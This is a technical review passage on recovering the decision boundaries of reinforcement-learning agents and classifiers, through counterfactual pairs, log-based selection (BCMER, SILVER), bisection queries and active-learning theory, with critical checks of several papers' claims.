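*Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) pairs each original example with its counterfactual and shows why these pairs can keep a student's decision boundary near the teacher's. If the teacher gives different answers for the two examples in a pair, its boundary must cross the line between them. If the student matches the teacher on both examples, the student's boundary must cross that line too, and the two crossings can be no further apart than the examples themselves.

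Suppose that no pair is wider than α, and that every point on either boundary is within ε of such a crossing. Then

H(teacher's boundary, student's boundary) ≤ α + ε

where H is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on one boundary lies from the other boundary. In the lane example, a pair at 8 and 2.9 seconds has a width of 5.1 seconds, so the bound is nearly useless. A pair at 3.1 and 2.9 seconds fixes the threshold to within 0.2 seconds.

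The condition on ε is harder to meet. Searches from visited states may not cross long stretches of the teacher's boundary. A decision tree can also violate the condition, because each edge of its boundary continues in a straight line until it meets another test's boundary, perhaps far beyond the last counterfactual state.

Hamman and colleagues tested the pairs on six text-classification tasks, using half as many original examples as standard distillation and adding a counterfactual for each. With 8 training examples in total, the pairs raised accuracy on film reviews from 71.4% to 83.5%, and they also raised it on the other five tasks. With 512 examples, the pairs gave slightly lower accuracy than standard distillation on four of the six tasks. The researchers suggest that the counterfactuals may become redundant once there is enough ordinary data.

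These figures measure correct answers, not agreement with the teacher. The gains also shrank considerably when the researchers removed the teacher's probabilities and kept only the labels. This calls for caution in extracting rules, because a tree fitted only to action names contains no information about when the agent was almost undecided.

Training only on states near the boundary can harm the student. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) distilled models that answer questions about a passage of text. The student did worse when they chose training examples on which the teacher only slightly preferred its answer to the alternatives. It did better when they paired such examples with edited passages that changed the teacher's answer. On one set of trivia questions, training with 32 pairs raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 8.77 percentage points over standard distillation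 with the same budget.

In *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate an expert driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. They fitted a tree-based model to the expert's actions, searched it for counterfactual scenes, and added those scenes to the training data with the expert's response. The network reached a driving score of 84.2%, 15.02 percentage points above the previous best model.

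The driving score does not measure how closely the network's decision boundary matches the expert's. But the expert is a program with written rules, so a researcher could compare the conditions under which it brakes with those recovered from the counterfactual scenes.

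## Selecting boundary states from recorded experience

An investigator may have a log of what an agent did, but no copy of the agent to query and no simulator to run it in. She can still search the log for the states closest to a change of action and base her description of the agent on those. Because these states all occurred, none of them is an impossible scene, such as two overlapping cars.

Liu and colleagues, whose plots showed recorded states clustering in a few places, proposed a method of this kind called Boundary Characterization via the Minimum Experience Retention (BCMER). It measures distances between the recorded states directly. A later method, SILVER, first converts each state into Shapley values, which measure how much each quantity in the state contributed to the agent's choice of action.

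### How BCMER chooses the states to keep

BCMER applies the same test to every recorded state s:

1. Find the nearest recorded state in which the agent took a different action. Call it s′.
2. Look for another recorded state with the same action as s that is closer to s′ than s is.
3. If there is one, drop s as an interior point. Otherwise keep s as a boundary point.

The kept states then serve as the surrogate. In a new state, the surrogate takes the action paired with the nearest kept state. This method produces no if-then rules, but a person can look up the recorded state behind each decision.

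Suppose the lane-changing agent switches at 3 seconds, and the log contains lane changes at 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds and decisions to stay in lane at 8, 9 and 10. BCMER keeps only the states at 2 and 8 seconds. The surrogate gives a new state the action of the nearer of these two, so its threshold is 5 seconds, the same as the decision tree's. The two kept states also show that the agent's own threshold could lie anywhere between 2 and 8 seconds.

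Liu and colleagues first considered a more direct test that counts a state as interior if it lies inside a triangle formed by three recorded states with the same action. When four quantities describe each state, as in CartPole, the triangle becomes a solid with five corners, and 10,000 states can form about 8 × 10¹⁷ of these solids. BCMER only needs the distances between pairs of states, and there are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 states.

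The paper describes the test in two slightly different ways. The steps above follow its equations, but an illustration also requires the other state to be closer to s than s′ is, so that it lies roughly between the two. This condition matters a lot if the agent switches more than once. For example, the agent from the previous section changes lane below 3 seconds and also, as a quirk, between 5 and 6. Its log contains lane changes at 1, 2 and 5.5 seconds, and the other action at 4, 8 and 9.

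With the extra condition, BCMER keeps the states at 2, 4, 5.5 and 8 seconds, and the surrogate acts exactly as it would with all six. Without the condition, BCMER keeps only the states at 4 and 5.5 seconds. For example, it drops the state at 2 seconds because 5.5 is closer to 4 than 2 is, even though 5.5 is on the other side of 4. The surrogate then stays in its lane below 4.75 seconds and changes lane above that, which is wrong in four of the six recorded states. Implementations should therefore include the extra condition.

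### A dropped state can change the surrogate's action

Liu and colleagues argue that interior points have no effect on a surrogate that copies the action of the nearest recorded state. They say that the boundary point nearest to any new state has the same action as the nearest point in the full log. This is false even with the extra condition, and three recorded states are enough to show it. Suppose the agent takes action A at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and action B at (1, 0).

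For the state at (0, 1), the nearest state with a different action is (1, 0), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The state at (0, 0) also has action A and is at a distance of 1 from each of them, so it counts as lying between them, and BCMER drops (0, 1). It keeps (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are each other's nearest state with a different action.

Now consider a new state at (0.6, 1):

| Recorded state | Action | Distance from (0.6, 1) | Kept by BCMER |
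|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 0.60 | no |
| (1, 0) | B | 1.08 | yes |
| (0, 0) | A | 1.17 | yes |

With the full log, the surrogate copies the action recorded at (0, 1), which is A. After the selection, the nearest remaining state is (1, 0), so the surrogate takes action B. The same change occurs in every state whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second coordinate is larger than its first. Within the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), these states cover an eighth of the area.

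However, a state can be far from the nearest state with a different action and still determine part of the boundary. Each recorded state has a cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other recorded state. If all the neighbouring cells have the same action as the state, the investigator can drop it safely, because its neighbours will assign that action to the points in its cell. The cell of (0, 1) also borders the cell of (1, 0), which has a different action, so (0, 1) fails this stricter test. Computing the cells takes far more work as the number of quantities grows, which is a good reason to use an approximation, but the resulting selection can move the surrogate's boundary.

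Investigators using BCMER still have to choose the units for the state variables, although Liu and colleagues also describe the method as having no settings to tune. In the standard version of Mountain Car, positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocities only from −0.07 to 0.07. Suppose the car is at −0.5 and moving left at 0.05. In raw units, a recorded state with the car at the same position but moving right at 0.05 is 0.10 away, and one with the car at −0.65 and moving left at 0.05 is 0.15 away. The surrogate would copy the action from the first state because it is nearer, even though the car is moving in the opposite direction and a good driver in this task responds mainly to the direction of travel.

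### What the BCMER experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested BCMER in Predator-Prey, CartPole, Mountain Car and Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In each game, the teacher was a DQN agent. For comparison, they fitted decision trees with 5 and 10 layers to all the recorded states, choosing splits by Gini impurity or entropy.

BCMER kept between 1.4% and 19.1% of the states in logs of 10,000, or 140 to 1,910 states. The share fell as the logs grew, which makes sense because new states in the middle of a region add nothing to its edge. A rough calculation suggests that the savings depend heavily on d, the number of quantities describing each state. If n states are spread evenly, the typical gap between neighbours is about n^(−1/d) of the full range, and the share of states within one gap of a boundary is of the same order. For 10,000 states, that share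 is about 1% with two quantities, 10% with four, and 68% with the 24 that Samadi and colleagues used for highway scenes. Real recordings are uneven, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that BCMER would save much less on the highway scenes.

Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the BCMER surrogate agreed with the teacher more often than any of the trees did in Predator-Prey, but at least one tree did better in each of the other three environments. Its return was almost the same as the teacher's except in Flappy Bird, where it lost an amount the researchers consider acceptable.

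Agreement was measured only in states that the teacher visited, so the results are weak evidence about parts of the boundary that the teacher seldom approaches.

The comparison also changed both the type of surrogate and the data, because the trees used all the states and the nearest-state surrogates used only the selected ones. Comparing a nearest-state surrogate that uses the full log with one that uses only the selection would show whether the dropped states matter. If Liu and colleagues' claim were true, the two would agree everywhere. The three nearest-state models in their experiments all search the same selected states (by brute force, a KD tree or a ball tree), so they should give the same answers apart from ties. Without the full-log surrogate, it isn't clear whether the loss in Flappy Bird came from the selection or from copying the nearest state's action.

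### Fitting rules to the selected states

An investigator who prefers if-then rules could give the selected states to a rule learner. This might help the learner capture small exceptions, which learners such as the one used by Coppens and colleagues tend to miss. In their muddy grid, the agent makes a detour in 4 of the 399 cells, or 1%. Under the refined rules, 50 cells have a neighbour with a different action. If we keep only those cells, the four exceptions make up 8% of them, so a rule that gets them wrong loses a noticeable amount of accuracy.

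The selection also gives prominence to mislabelled states. Many DQN agents occasionally take a random action to keep exploring. If 1% of the actions in a log of 10,000 are random, up to 100 states may be labelled with an action the agent doesn't prefer. When a tree is fitted, the correct labels around a wrong one in the middle of a region can outweigh it, but BCMER will usually keep the mislabelled state as a boundary point, together with a correctly labelled state next to it. With only 140 states kept in the best case, these false boundary points could outnumber the real ones. Turning exploration off while recording, or labelling each state with the agent's preferred action, would prevent this.

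### How SILVER uses Shapley values

In Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, the search for boundary states takes place among Shapley values instead of the original quantities. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the earnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the n quantities in the state, and the earnings are the agent's output. The Shapley value of quantity i is

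φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the other quantities, including the empty set, and |C| is the number of quantities in C. For an agent that outputs an action, v(C) is the average action over the visited states that share the current values of the quantities in C. Averaging requires actions to have numerical values, such as −1 for staying in the lane and 1 for changing lanes. The bracket on the right is the amount by which knowing quantity i changes the average, and the formula averages this amount over every order in which one could learn the quantities.

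The values depend on which states the agent visited, so they can credit a quantity that the agent ignores. In an earlier example, other cars cut in only when the agent was driving slower than 20 metres a second. Suppose this happens in 10% of the recorded states, and the agent changes lane in all of these and in no others. The average action is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. In a lane-changing state, knowing either the short time to collision or the low speed raises the average to 1. Each therefore gets half of the 1.8 increase, or 0.9, although only the time to collision affects the agent's choice. Li, Siddique and Cao chose this definition because it takes account of correlations between quantities, but those correlations depend on the traffic as much as on the agent.

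The method, which later work calls SILVER, proceeds as follows:

1. Run the trained agent for 100 episodes and record the states.
2. Compute the Shapley values of all the quantities in each state, and treat them as the coordinates of a point.
3. Sort the points into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
4. For each pair of clusters, find a point about equally far from both centres.
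5. Look up the recorded state that the point came from.
6. Fit a linear formula to these states and use its sign to choose between the two actions.

Step 5 is simple because the researchers store each state with its Shapley values. Every boundary state comes from these stored states, so the agent has already visited it.

The formula printed for step 4 minimises the difference between the two squared distances without taking its absolute value. Taken literally, it picks a state as deep as possible inside one cluster instead of one near the boundary. The algorithm as described also yields only one state for each pair of clusters, but defining a plane in CartPole's four-dimensional state space takes at least four. The plots show several boundary points, so the researchers presumably used more than one per pair.

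### Distance among Shapley values

It's doubtful that a point midway between two clusters of Shapley values comes from a state near the decision boundary. The Shapley values in a state always add up to the agent's output there minus its average output. If the agent's only input is the time to collision, and it changes lane in 10% of states, the Shapley value is 1.8 in every lane-changing state and −0.2 in every other state. A lane change at 1.9 seconds therefore has the same Shapley value as one at 0.5 seconds, although 1.9 is much closer to 3 seconds, where the agent switches actions.

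With several quantities, the individual values can differ from state to state, but their total is the same for every state with the same action. Li, Siddique and Cao use this to prove that all states are equally far from the surface separating two actions in the space of Shapley values, and they regard the result as a foundation for the method. It seems to me more of a problem, because a distance that is the same for every state can't be used to identify the states near the boundary. Step 4 can still select some states by their distances from the cluster centres, but these are states where the credit is divided among the quantities in an unusual way for the action, and a small change to such a state need not make the agent switch actions.

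The method gets more information from agents that output probabilities, such as PPO and A2C agents. For these agents, the total varies with the probability of the action, so states where the agent is nearly undecided can fall between the clusters.

### Formulas for CartPole and Mountain Car

Li, Siddique and Cao applied the method to DQN, PPO and A2C agents in CartPole and in a version of Mountain Car with two actions. Their formula for the DQN agent in CartPole is short enough to check by hand:

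IF 0.5 × position + 0.687 × velocity + 1.09 × angle + angular velocity < −0.018 THEN push left, ELSE push right.

The cart thus moves in the direction the pole is falling. All three CartPole formulas earned the maximum return of 500 in a 10-episode test.

In Mountain Car, the formula for DQN did slightly worse than the agent, while those for PPO and A2C did better than theirs. The printed formula for A2C is

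IF 0.003 × position − velocity − 0.12 > 0 THEN push left, ELSE push right.

In the standard units, the left-hand side never rises above about −0.05, so the car would always push right and never get out of the valley. The same is true of the formula for PPO. These can't be the formulas that outperformed the agents unless the inputs were in other units. The two agents may have received rescaled positions and velocities, and a reader would need to know the scaling before using either formula to find where the agent switches actions.

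### Labelling the boundary points with the agent's actions

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (October 2025) extended the method to agents with many actions. They point out that with many clusters, a point may lie near several at once, so its position no longer indicates which action it stands for. They instead look up the recorded state, query the agent there, and label the state with the agent's action. They also add the missing absolute value in step 4.

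Querying the agent gives more reliable labels than guessing from clusters. But the agent chose an action in each of these states when it visited them, so if its policy is deterministic, a complete log would already contain the same labels.

The researchers tested the extension on DQN, PPO and A2C agents in two Atari games: MsPacman, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and RoadRunner, in which a bird flees from a coyote. A neural network reduced the images to 16 numbers, and the researchers computed Shapley values for states from 1,000 episodes per agent. MsPacman has 9 actions, which form 36 pairs, so the method selected 36 boundary points. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which form 153 pairs. The researchers then fitted decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the selected states.

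Thirty-six states are very few for describing how an agent chooses among nine actions, and they may not include examples of all nine. In a worked example for the PPO agent, the logistic model gives scores only for actions 5, 6, 7 and 8. If these are the only labels among the 36 states, none of the fitted models can learn when the agent takes the other five actions.

The clusters would then also not match the actions. Five missing actions form 10 pairs with each other, and the boundary point for each of these pairs would be labelled with neither of its two actions. Sorting the states by their recorded actions would avoid this mismatch and make the clustering unnecessary.

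Linear regression has the further problem of treating the action's number as a quantity and rounding the result down. In the usual numbering for MsPacman, 2 is right, 3 is left and 4 is down, so a state halfway between "right" and "down" would come out as "left". Linear regression was generally the weakest of the three models.

The trees usually earned the highest return. The tree for PPO slightly outperformed the agent in MsPacman, as did the trees for DQN and A2C in RoadRunner. A tree fitted to only 36 states could beat the original agent, possibly because the agent wasn't very good. The researchers compared each surrogate only with the original agent. A tree fitted to 36 randomly chosen states would have shown whether using boundary points affected the result.

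Higher fidelity did not always mean higher return. Averaged over 100 episodes, the logistic model for PPO in MsPacman agreed with the agent in 82.9% of states but earned a low return. The tree for DQN in RoadRunner agreed in only 54.7% but earned a higher return than the agent. Some of its disagreements may be harmless, since many of RoadRunner's 18 actions may have similar effects. But a tree that disagrees with the agent almost half the time describes poorly when the agent changes its action, even if the tree plays well.

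### What the 30 participants predicted

Qian and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They showed 30 participants, all with some training in reinforcement learning, states from MsPacman together with the decision tree for the PPO agent. In each of four trials, participants had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, and afterwards asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

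An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output. The study thus measured how well people can follow a tree, and someone could get every answer right without being able to predict the agent. One path in this tree reads:

IF feature 12 ≤ 14173.283 AND feature 4 ≤ 2304.729 AND feature 2 ≤ 6694.608 THEN take action 7.

A participant who has the 16 numbers can follow this tree easily, but she learns nothing from it about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and hope to get more meaningful ones from models that process both images and language. A high trust rating for such a tree could even be a bad sign if the participant then trusted it as a description of the agent.

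### When the log has a gap

Selection works best when the agent often crosses its decision boundary in small steps. A log with one state per second may then include a state at 3.4 seconds where the agent stays and one at 2.4 seconds where it changes lane. BCMER can find such a pair among 10,000 states, which places the threshold between those two values. An investigator could also find the pair by sorting the log, but that gets much harder when the switch depends on several quantities.

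In light traffic, the recorded states are all below 2 or above 8 seconds. A second agent that switches at 7 seconds instead of 3 would visit the same states and take the same actions in this traffic, so the two agents' logs would be identical. BCMER would select the same states from both logs and put both thresholds at 5 seconds. SILVER can't do better with deterministic agents, because their Shapley values would be identical too. Querying the agents at the selected states wouldn't help, because both would take the same actions there.

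If the log also contains the agent's action values, the investigator might be able to guess where the boundary lies. In the earlier example, staying was worth 2t and changing lane was worth 6, where t is the time to collision. The difference is 4 at 1 second and 2 at 2 seconds, and a straight line through these points reaches zero at 3 seconds, which is the true threshold. This works because the values in the example are linear. A neural network's values can change slope anywhere between 2 and 8 seconds, so the investigator would still have to check the guess by querying the agent in a state that the log does not contain.

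## Querying the agent to locate its boundary

From the light-traffic log, the investigator can tell only that the lane-changing agent's threshold lies between 2 and 8 seconds, and choosing states from the log more cleverly won't narrow that range. She can narrow it if she can query the agent in any state she likes, including those missing from the log. For example, she might feed her own inputs to a copy of the network or place the cars wherever she wants in a simulator.

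### Halving the gap

The investigator knows that the agent changes lane at 2 seconds and stays at 8. She queries the midpoint, 5 seconds, and the agent stays, so it must switch somewhere between 2 and 5. At 3.5 seconds it stays again, and at 2.75 it changes lane, which leaves the range from 2.75 to 3.5. This is bisection. Each query halves the range, so after n queries a gap of width w has shrunk to

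w / 2ⁿ

Ten queries reduce the 6-second gap to about 0.006 seconds. The closest states on either side of the boundary are then at 2.996 and 3.002 seconds, and a decision tree that has both in its training data puts the threshold at 2.999.

If she instead queried n random states in the gap, the remaining range would on average be

2w / (n + 2)

This is an average over all the places where the threshold could lie. For 10 random queries it is 1 second, and she would need 2,046 to match 10 steps of bisection. Evenly spaced queries leave w/(n + 1), or 0.55 seconds for 10 queries, which is better than random queries but still much worse than bisection.

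Bisection needs only two states in which the agent acts differently and a path between them. A state and its counterfactual meet this requirement, so bisection can correct a counterfactual search that overshoots the boundary. In an earlier example, a search that started at 1 second ended at 5.1 seconds and passed the teacher check, although the teacher's boundary was at 3 seconds. Ten queries to the teacher between 1 and 5.1 seconds would locate that boundary to within 0.004 seconds.

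For the highway agent, the path could run between two whole scenes, with every vehicle's position and speed changing gradually from one to the other. The investigator would redraw each intermediate scene as images and query the agent on them, though some of these scenes might be impossible in real traffic. If the agent brakes in the middle of a path from "stay" to "change lane", each half contains at least one boundary, and she can keep searching both.

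### Several quantities and random answers

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three forms. In stream-based learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide at once whether to request a label. In pool-based learning, the learner selects examples from a fixed collection, such as a log. In membership query learning, which Angluin described in 1988, the learner makes up its own examples, as bisection does. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) contrasts active learning with passive learning, in which labelled examples come from a distribution that the learner does not control. Learning from a recording of an agent is much closer to passive learning.

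One threshold on one quantity is the easiest case for an active learner. If the agent's switching point also depends on its speed, the boundary is a curve, and each bisection finds only one point on it. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes how Castro and Nowak handled this in 2007. They treated the boundary as a function that gives the threshold on one quantity for every combination of the others:

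1. Divide the range of the other quantities into cells.
2. Pick a line through each cell and search along it for the threshold.
3. Extend the result to the rest of the cell, relying on the smoothness of the boundary.

Suppose there are d quantities, each running from 0 to 1, and the threshold never moves by more than the other quantities do. Locating the boundary to within about 0.01 then takes 7 queries in each of roughly 100^(d−1) cells, while an even grid takes about 100^d queries. With two quantities, that is 700 queries against 10,000. The reduction is about 14-fold for any number of quantities, which is too small to help with the 24 quantities of the highway scenes, where the grid would need 10⁴⁸ queries.

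The shape of the boundary matters more. If it curves gently, joining neighbouring crossing points with straight lines gives an error that shrinks with the square of their spacing. About 10 cells per quantity may then be enough, which means 70 queries with two quantities. If the boundary is flat, 24 well-chosen crossing points determine it even with 24 quantities, which takes 240 queries at 10 per point. But the investigator seldom knows the shape in advance.

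These counts assume that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. If it samples its actions from a probability distribution, one unlucky answer can make bisection permanently discard the half that contains the boundary. *An Adaptive Strategy* describes the difficulty by how quickly the probability of an answer moves away from 0.5 as the state moves away from the boundary.

Suppose the agent stays with a probability of 50% at 3 seconds, and that this rises by 10 percentage points per second. At 5 seconds, where it stays 70% of the time, the majority answer from 15 repeated queries is right 95% of the time. At 3.1 seconds, reaching the same 95% takes about 6,800 queries. Halving the distance to the boundary quadruples the number of repeats needed, so halving the error in locating the boundary takes about four times as many queries. With random queries it takes about eight times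 as many, because only half as many fall within the smaller distance. Choosing the queries still helps, but much less than when the agent always gives the same answer in the same state.

An investigator who has the network can avoid this problem by reading off its most probable action. She needs the repeated queries only if the agent's actions are all she can see.

### Earlier work on classifiers

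Researchers were extracting rules from classifiers in this way long before anyone tried it on reinforcement-learning agents. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) lists 21 methods, the earliest from 1994. That method fitted rules to a neural network's outputs. Among the paper's own generators, the closest match to it draws points uniformly at random.

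Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) concentrated the artificial points near the decision boundary. Their method, ALBA, extracts rules from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples called support vectors. Because these usually lie close to the boundary, ALBA generates extra points around them, labels those points with the classifier's predictions, and trains an ordinary rule learner on all the data. On several public datasets, the rules became more accurate and easier to understand. Accuracy here means predicting the correct answers, not fidelity to the classifier.

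ALPA, the successor to ALBA, works with any classifier that outputs a confidence score. In *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, Junqué de Fortuny and Martens (2014) generated artificial points around the training examples on which the classifier was least confident, queried the classifier for labels, and fitted trees or rules. They tested ALPA on neural networks, support vector machines and random forests using 25 datasets, and report significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than with traditional rule learners.

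This is evidence for adding artificial points, but weak evidence for adding them near the boundary. ALPA's advantage over traditional learners could come partly from having more labelled data, wherever the points lie. According to Arzamasov and colleagues, the ALPA experiments covered only a few other extraction methods, and compared them only implicitly. The rules were also similar in size to the baseline's, which had no size limit.

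Arzamasov and colleagues compared ways of generating points, including ALPA's, on 30 datasets. They started from 100 or 400 examples, trained random forests and boosted trees as the classifiers to be explained, and limited some of the extracted trees to eight leaves and the rule lists to eight rules. When rule size was controlled, most generators from earlier rule-extraction work did not improve accuracy on average. Some generators new to rule extraction did better, and they were also competitive at explaining the classifiers. Extra queries therefore don't necessarily improve short rules.

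One method on the list, from 1999, does almost the opposite of ALPA. It was left out of the tests because its description was unclear, so the comparison lacks an interesting contrast.

ALPA would also have trouble with the lane-changing agent. Its artificial points must not differ much from the training data, and in light traffic the recorded states closest to the boundary are at 2 and 8 seconds. New points within half a second of these would reach only 2.5 and 7.5 seconds. The agent changes lane at 2.5 seconds and stays in its lane at 7.5, so the tree's threshold remains at 5. Choosing points near low-confidence examples works well when the data already come close to the boundary. *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models* describes a more adaptive way to fit a decision tree, repeatedly choosing new points based on the model's outputs so far.

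### Pokou's theory of boundary queries

In *A Geometric Theory*, Pokou applies the idea to policies and treats the decision boundary itself as the thing to estimate. In the interior of an action region, a small change in the state never changes the action, so further queries there contribute little to locating the boundary. Queries should therefore go to a band of states like the neighbourhood B(ε) described earlier, except that it counts near-ties between any two actions, up to a small difference τ:

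B(τ) = {s : |Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)| ≤ τ for some pair of different actions a and a′}

Pokou claims that the band shrinks to exactly the decision boundary as τ goes to zero. This is true with two actions but can fail with three. In the first lane example, staying and changing lane had equal values at 4 seconds, but braking was better than both. The band contains that state no matter how small τ is, even though the agent brakes on both sides of it. The earlier definition, which uses the action gap, avoids this problem.

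If retraining changes no action value by more than ε, the preferred action can change only in states where the action gap is at most 2ε, which also limits how far the boundary can move. In the earlier example, staying has a value of 2t and changing lane has a value of 6. If neither value changes by more than 0.5, the new threshold must lie between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. An investigator who wants a rule that survives such changes has little reason to make ten queries, since three already narrow the interval containing the threshold to 0.75 seconds.

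The policy cannot in general be reconstructed from the boundary alone, although Pokou also claims that it can. An agent that changes lane below 3 seconds and stays in its lane above that has the same boundary as one that does the opposite. To tell them apart, the investigator also needs to know the action in each region. Pokou relies on these action labels in the later proof that a policy and its boundary take about the same number of bits to describe.

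The claim holds if the actions appear in a known order and the agent uses all of them, because the order then determines the labels. In practice, the queries already provide the labels, since each one returns an action.

The theory makes the strong assumption that the policy is monotone, which means that the actions have an order and the agent never moves to a lower action as the state increases. The main condition for this is increasing differences, which requires that the advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as the state increases. The lane example satisfies this condition because the advantage of staying over changing lane is 2t − 6, which grows with t.

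But the theorem that derives thresholds also assumes submodularity, which as printed requires that the advantage never grow, the exact reverse of increasing differences. Both conditions can hold only if the advantage is constant, and then the agent would never switch actions as the time to collision rises. This looks like a mistake that could be fixed by dropping submodularity, since increasing differences is the standard condition for a monotone policy.

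Pokou also assumes convexity. A set of states is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. For every pair of actions, the states where the first is at least as good as the second must form a convex set, and the same must hold with the actions swapped. If two convex sets together cover the state space, the boundary between them has to be flat, unless the actions tie over a whole area. The assumption therefore rules out curved boundaries, including the smooth curves in the experiments. It also explains why the theory gives such optimistic estimates for problems with many quantities, because a few hundred queries may be enough when the boundaries are flat.

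Pokou says that the results do not extend to every policy. According to Proposition 31, they can fail if the action regions break up into ever more pieces, if the regions' shapes become arbitrarily complicated, or if the policy stops being monotone. The number of actions then no longer limits the complexity of the boundary, and describing the boundary can be as hard as describing the action values. A trained network is not guaranteed to avoid any of these problems. The Mountain Car network that Engelhardt and colleagues plotted, with its patches of unexpected actions, seems to be an example.

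### Active against uniform queries

Pokou tested the approach on artificial policies over two-dimensional states, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. The main experiment used policies with four actions, separated by smooth boundaries that never cross. Each policy returned an action for any state queried, with no trained agent or defined reward.

The active method looks for neighbouring areas where the agent takes different actions, then bisects between them in at most 22 steps for each boundary point. It uses only the agent's actions, so the experiments test bisection but not sampling from the band of states with small action gaps, which requires action values. The uniform method queries random states and reconstructs the boundaries from where the action changes.

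The table shows averages over 30 random repetitions and five families of policies. The boundary error is the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest misplacement of the boundary. Disagreement is the share of 100,000 test states in which the reconstructed policy chose a different action from the original.

| Query budget | Boundary error, active | Boundary error, uniform | Disagreement, active | Disagreement, uniform |
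|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.417 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.699 | 1.9% | 31.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.219 | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.00049 | 0.024 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.000061 | 0.015 | 0.004% | 0.8% |

The active method did far better at every budget. With 100 queries, its largest misplacement was about 2% of the square's width, while uniform querying needed between 2,000 and 5,000 queries to do as well. At the largest budget, the active method appears to have used only about 22,300 of its 100,000 queries.

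Bisection's advantage in disagreement grew from 11-fold at 100 queries to 210-fold at 100,000, but the second figure is probably due as much to the baseline's weakness as to bisection's strength. Between 25,000 and 100,000 queries, the uniform method's boundary error fell only from 0.018 to 0.015. The typical distance between neighbouring queries halves over that range, so a good reconstruction should have improved much more. The baseline also got worse between 100 and 200 queries, although Pokou describes the errors as falling steadily. A better method for reconstructing boundaries from random queries would probably narrow the difference.

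The two measures rose and fell together in most cases, as expected for boundaries of roughly fixed length. When a boundary moves a small distance, the area between its old and new positions is roughly that distance times its length. The two measures are linked in this way only when the test states are spread evenly.

Pokou then ran the same reconstruction on irregular policies, such as checkerboards and random labels. With about 22,100 queries, the reconstructed policy disagreed with the original in 18.6% of states, compared with 0.004% for the smooth policies. Pokou concludes that the assumptions are necessary for identifying a policy. This is fair for random labels, because no method could predict the action in a state without querying it. But 64 queries are enough to recover a checkerboard of 64 large squares exactly if the investigator knows the grid.

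The failure therefore shows the limits of this particular method. Pokou reports no uniform baseline for the irregular policies, where broad sampling would have been most likely to perform better.

Irregular policies also take more space to describe. A complexity index that counts regions and boundaries, among other things, was 53 for a smooth policy and 275 for an irregular one. In a separate test, bending the boundaries of a smooth policy by up to 0.10 raised its index only from 19.21 to 19.89. Extracted rules will likely follow a similar pattern, since small bends in the boundary need not lengthen the list much, but each scattered region needs its own rules.

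None of the experiments used recorded trajectories, although Pokou's general theory allows them as a source of data. The experiments compared only active queries with uniform ones. This comparison shows that the choice of queries matters a great deal when the boundary is smooth, but it does not test the objection of Samadi and colleagues, who compared boundary states with the states an agent visits on its own.

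### Regions that the search never finds

Bisection can also give a precise answer that leaves out part of the policy. Suppose the lane-changing agent also changes lane between 10 and 10.5 seconds, and the log contains no state in that strip. Bisection between 2 and 8 seconds finds the threshold at 3 and never queries the strip. The resulting rule locates that threshold to within a few thousandths of a second but is wrong about every state in the strip.

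A quirk inside the gap can cause an even larger error. If the agent also changes lane between 4.5 and 5.5 seconds, the first query, at 5, falls inside that strip, so the investigator continues between 5 and 8 and closes in on 5.5. She concludes that the agent changes lane below 5.5 seconds, which is wrong from 3 to 4.5. More bisection only makes the misleading threshold more precise, while a single query at 4 seconds would have revealed the mistake.

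The general problem is sampling bias. An active learner chooses its queries based on its current guess, so its labelled states soon stop being representative of the state space. If the guess leaves out a region, later data may never correct it.

More sophisticated ways of choosing queries have the same weakness. *Active Reinforcement Learning* describes a strategy that trains several models on different parts of the data and queries the point where they disagree most. In the lane example, the agent stays at every logged state above 8 seconds, so models trained on that log would probably all predict "stay" at 10.25 seconds too. With no disagreement there, the strategy would be unlikely to query that point.

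No method of choosing queries can get around this completely. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) derives a lower bound on the number of queries needed even when every answer is reliable. Up to a constant factor, it is

min{𝔰, v/ε}

Here ε is the share of states in which the learner may be wrong, and v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the possible rules are. The star number 𝔰 is the size of the largest set of states where, starting from some possible rule, the answer in any one state could change while the others stay the same. If the agent has a single threshold, 𝔰 is 2, because only the nearest state on each side of the threshold can change independently. The bound is then small, and bisection is fast. If the agent may also have a narrow strip somewhere, 𝔰 is infinite, because the strip could cover any one of the states and miss the rest. The number of queries must then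 grow in proportion to 1/ε.

The remedy is to spend some of the queries on broad exploration. If a missed region takes up a share p of the states being sampled, the chance that m independent random queries all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵐ

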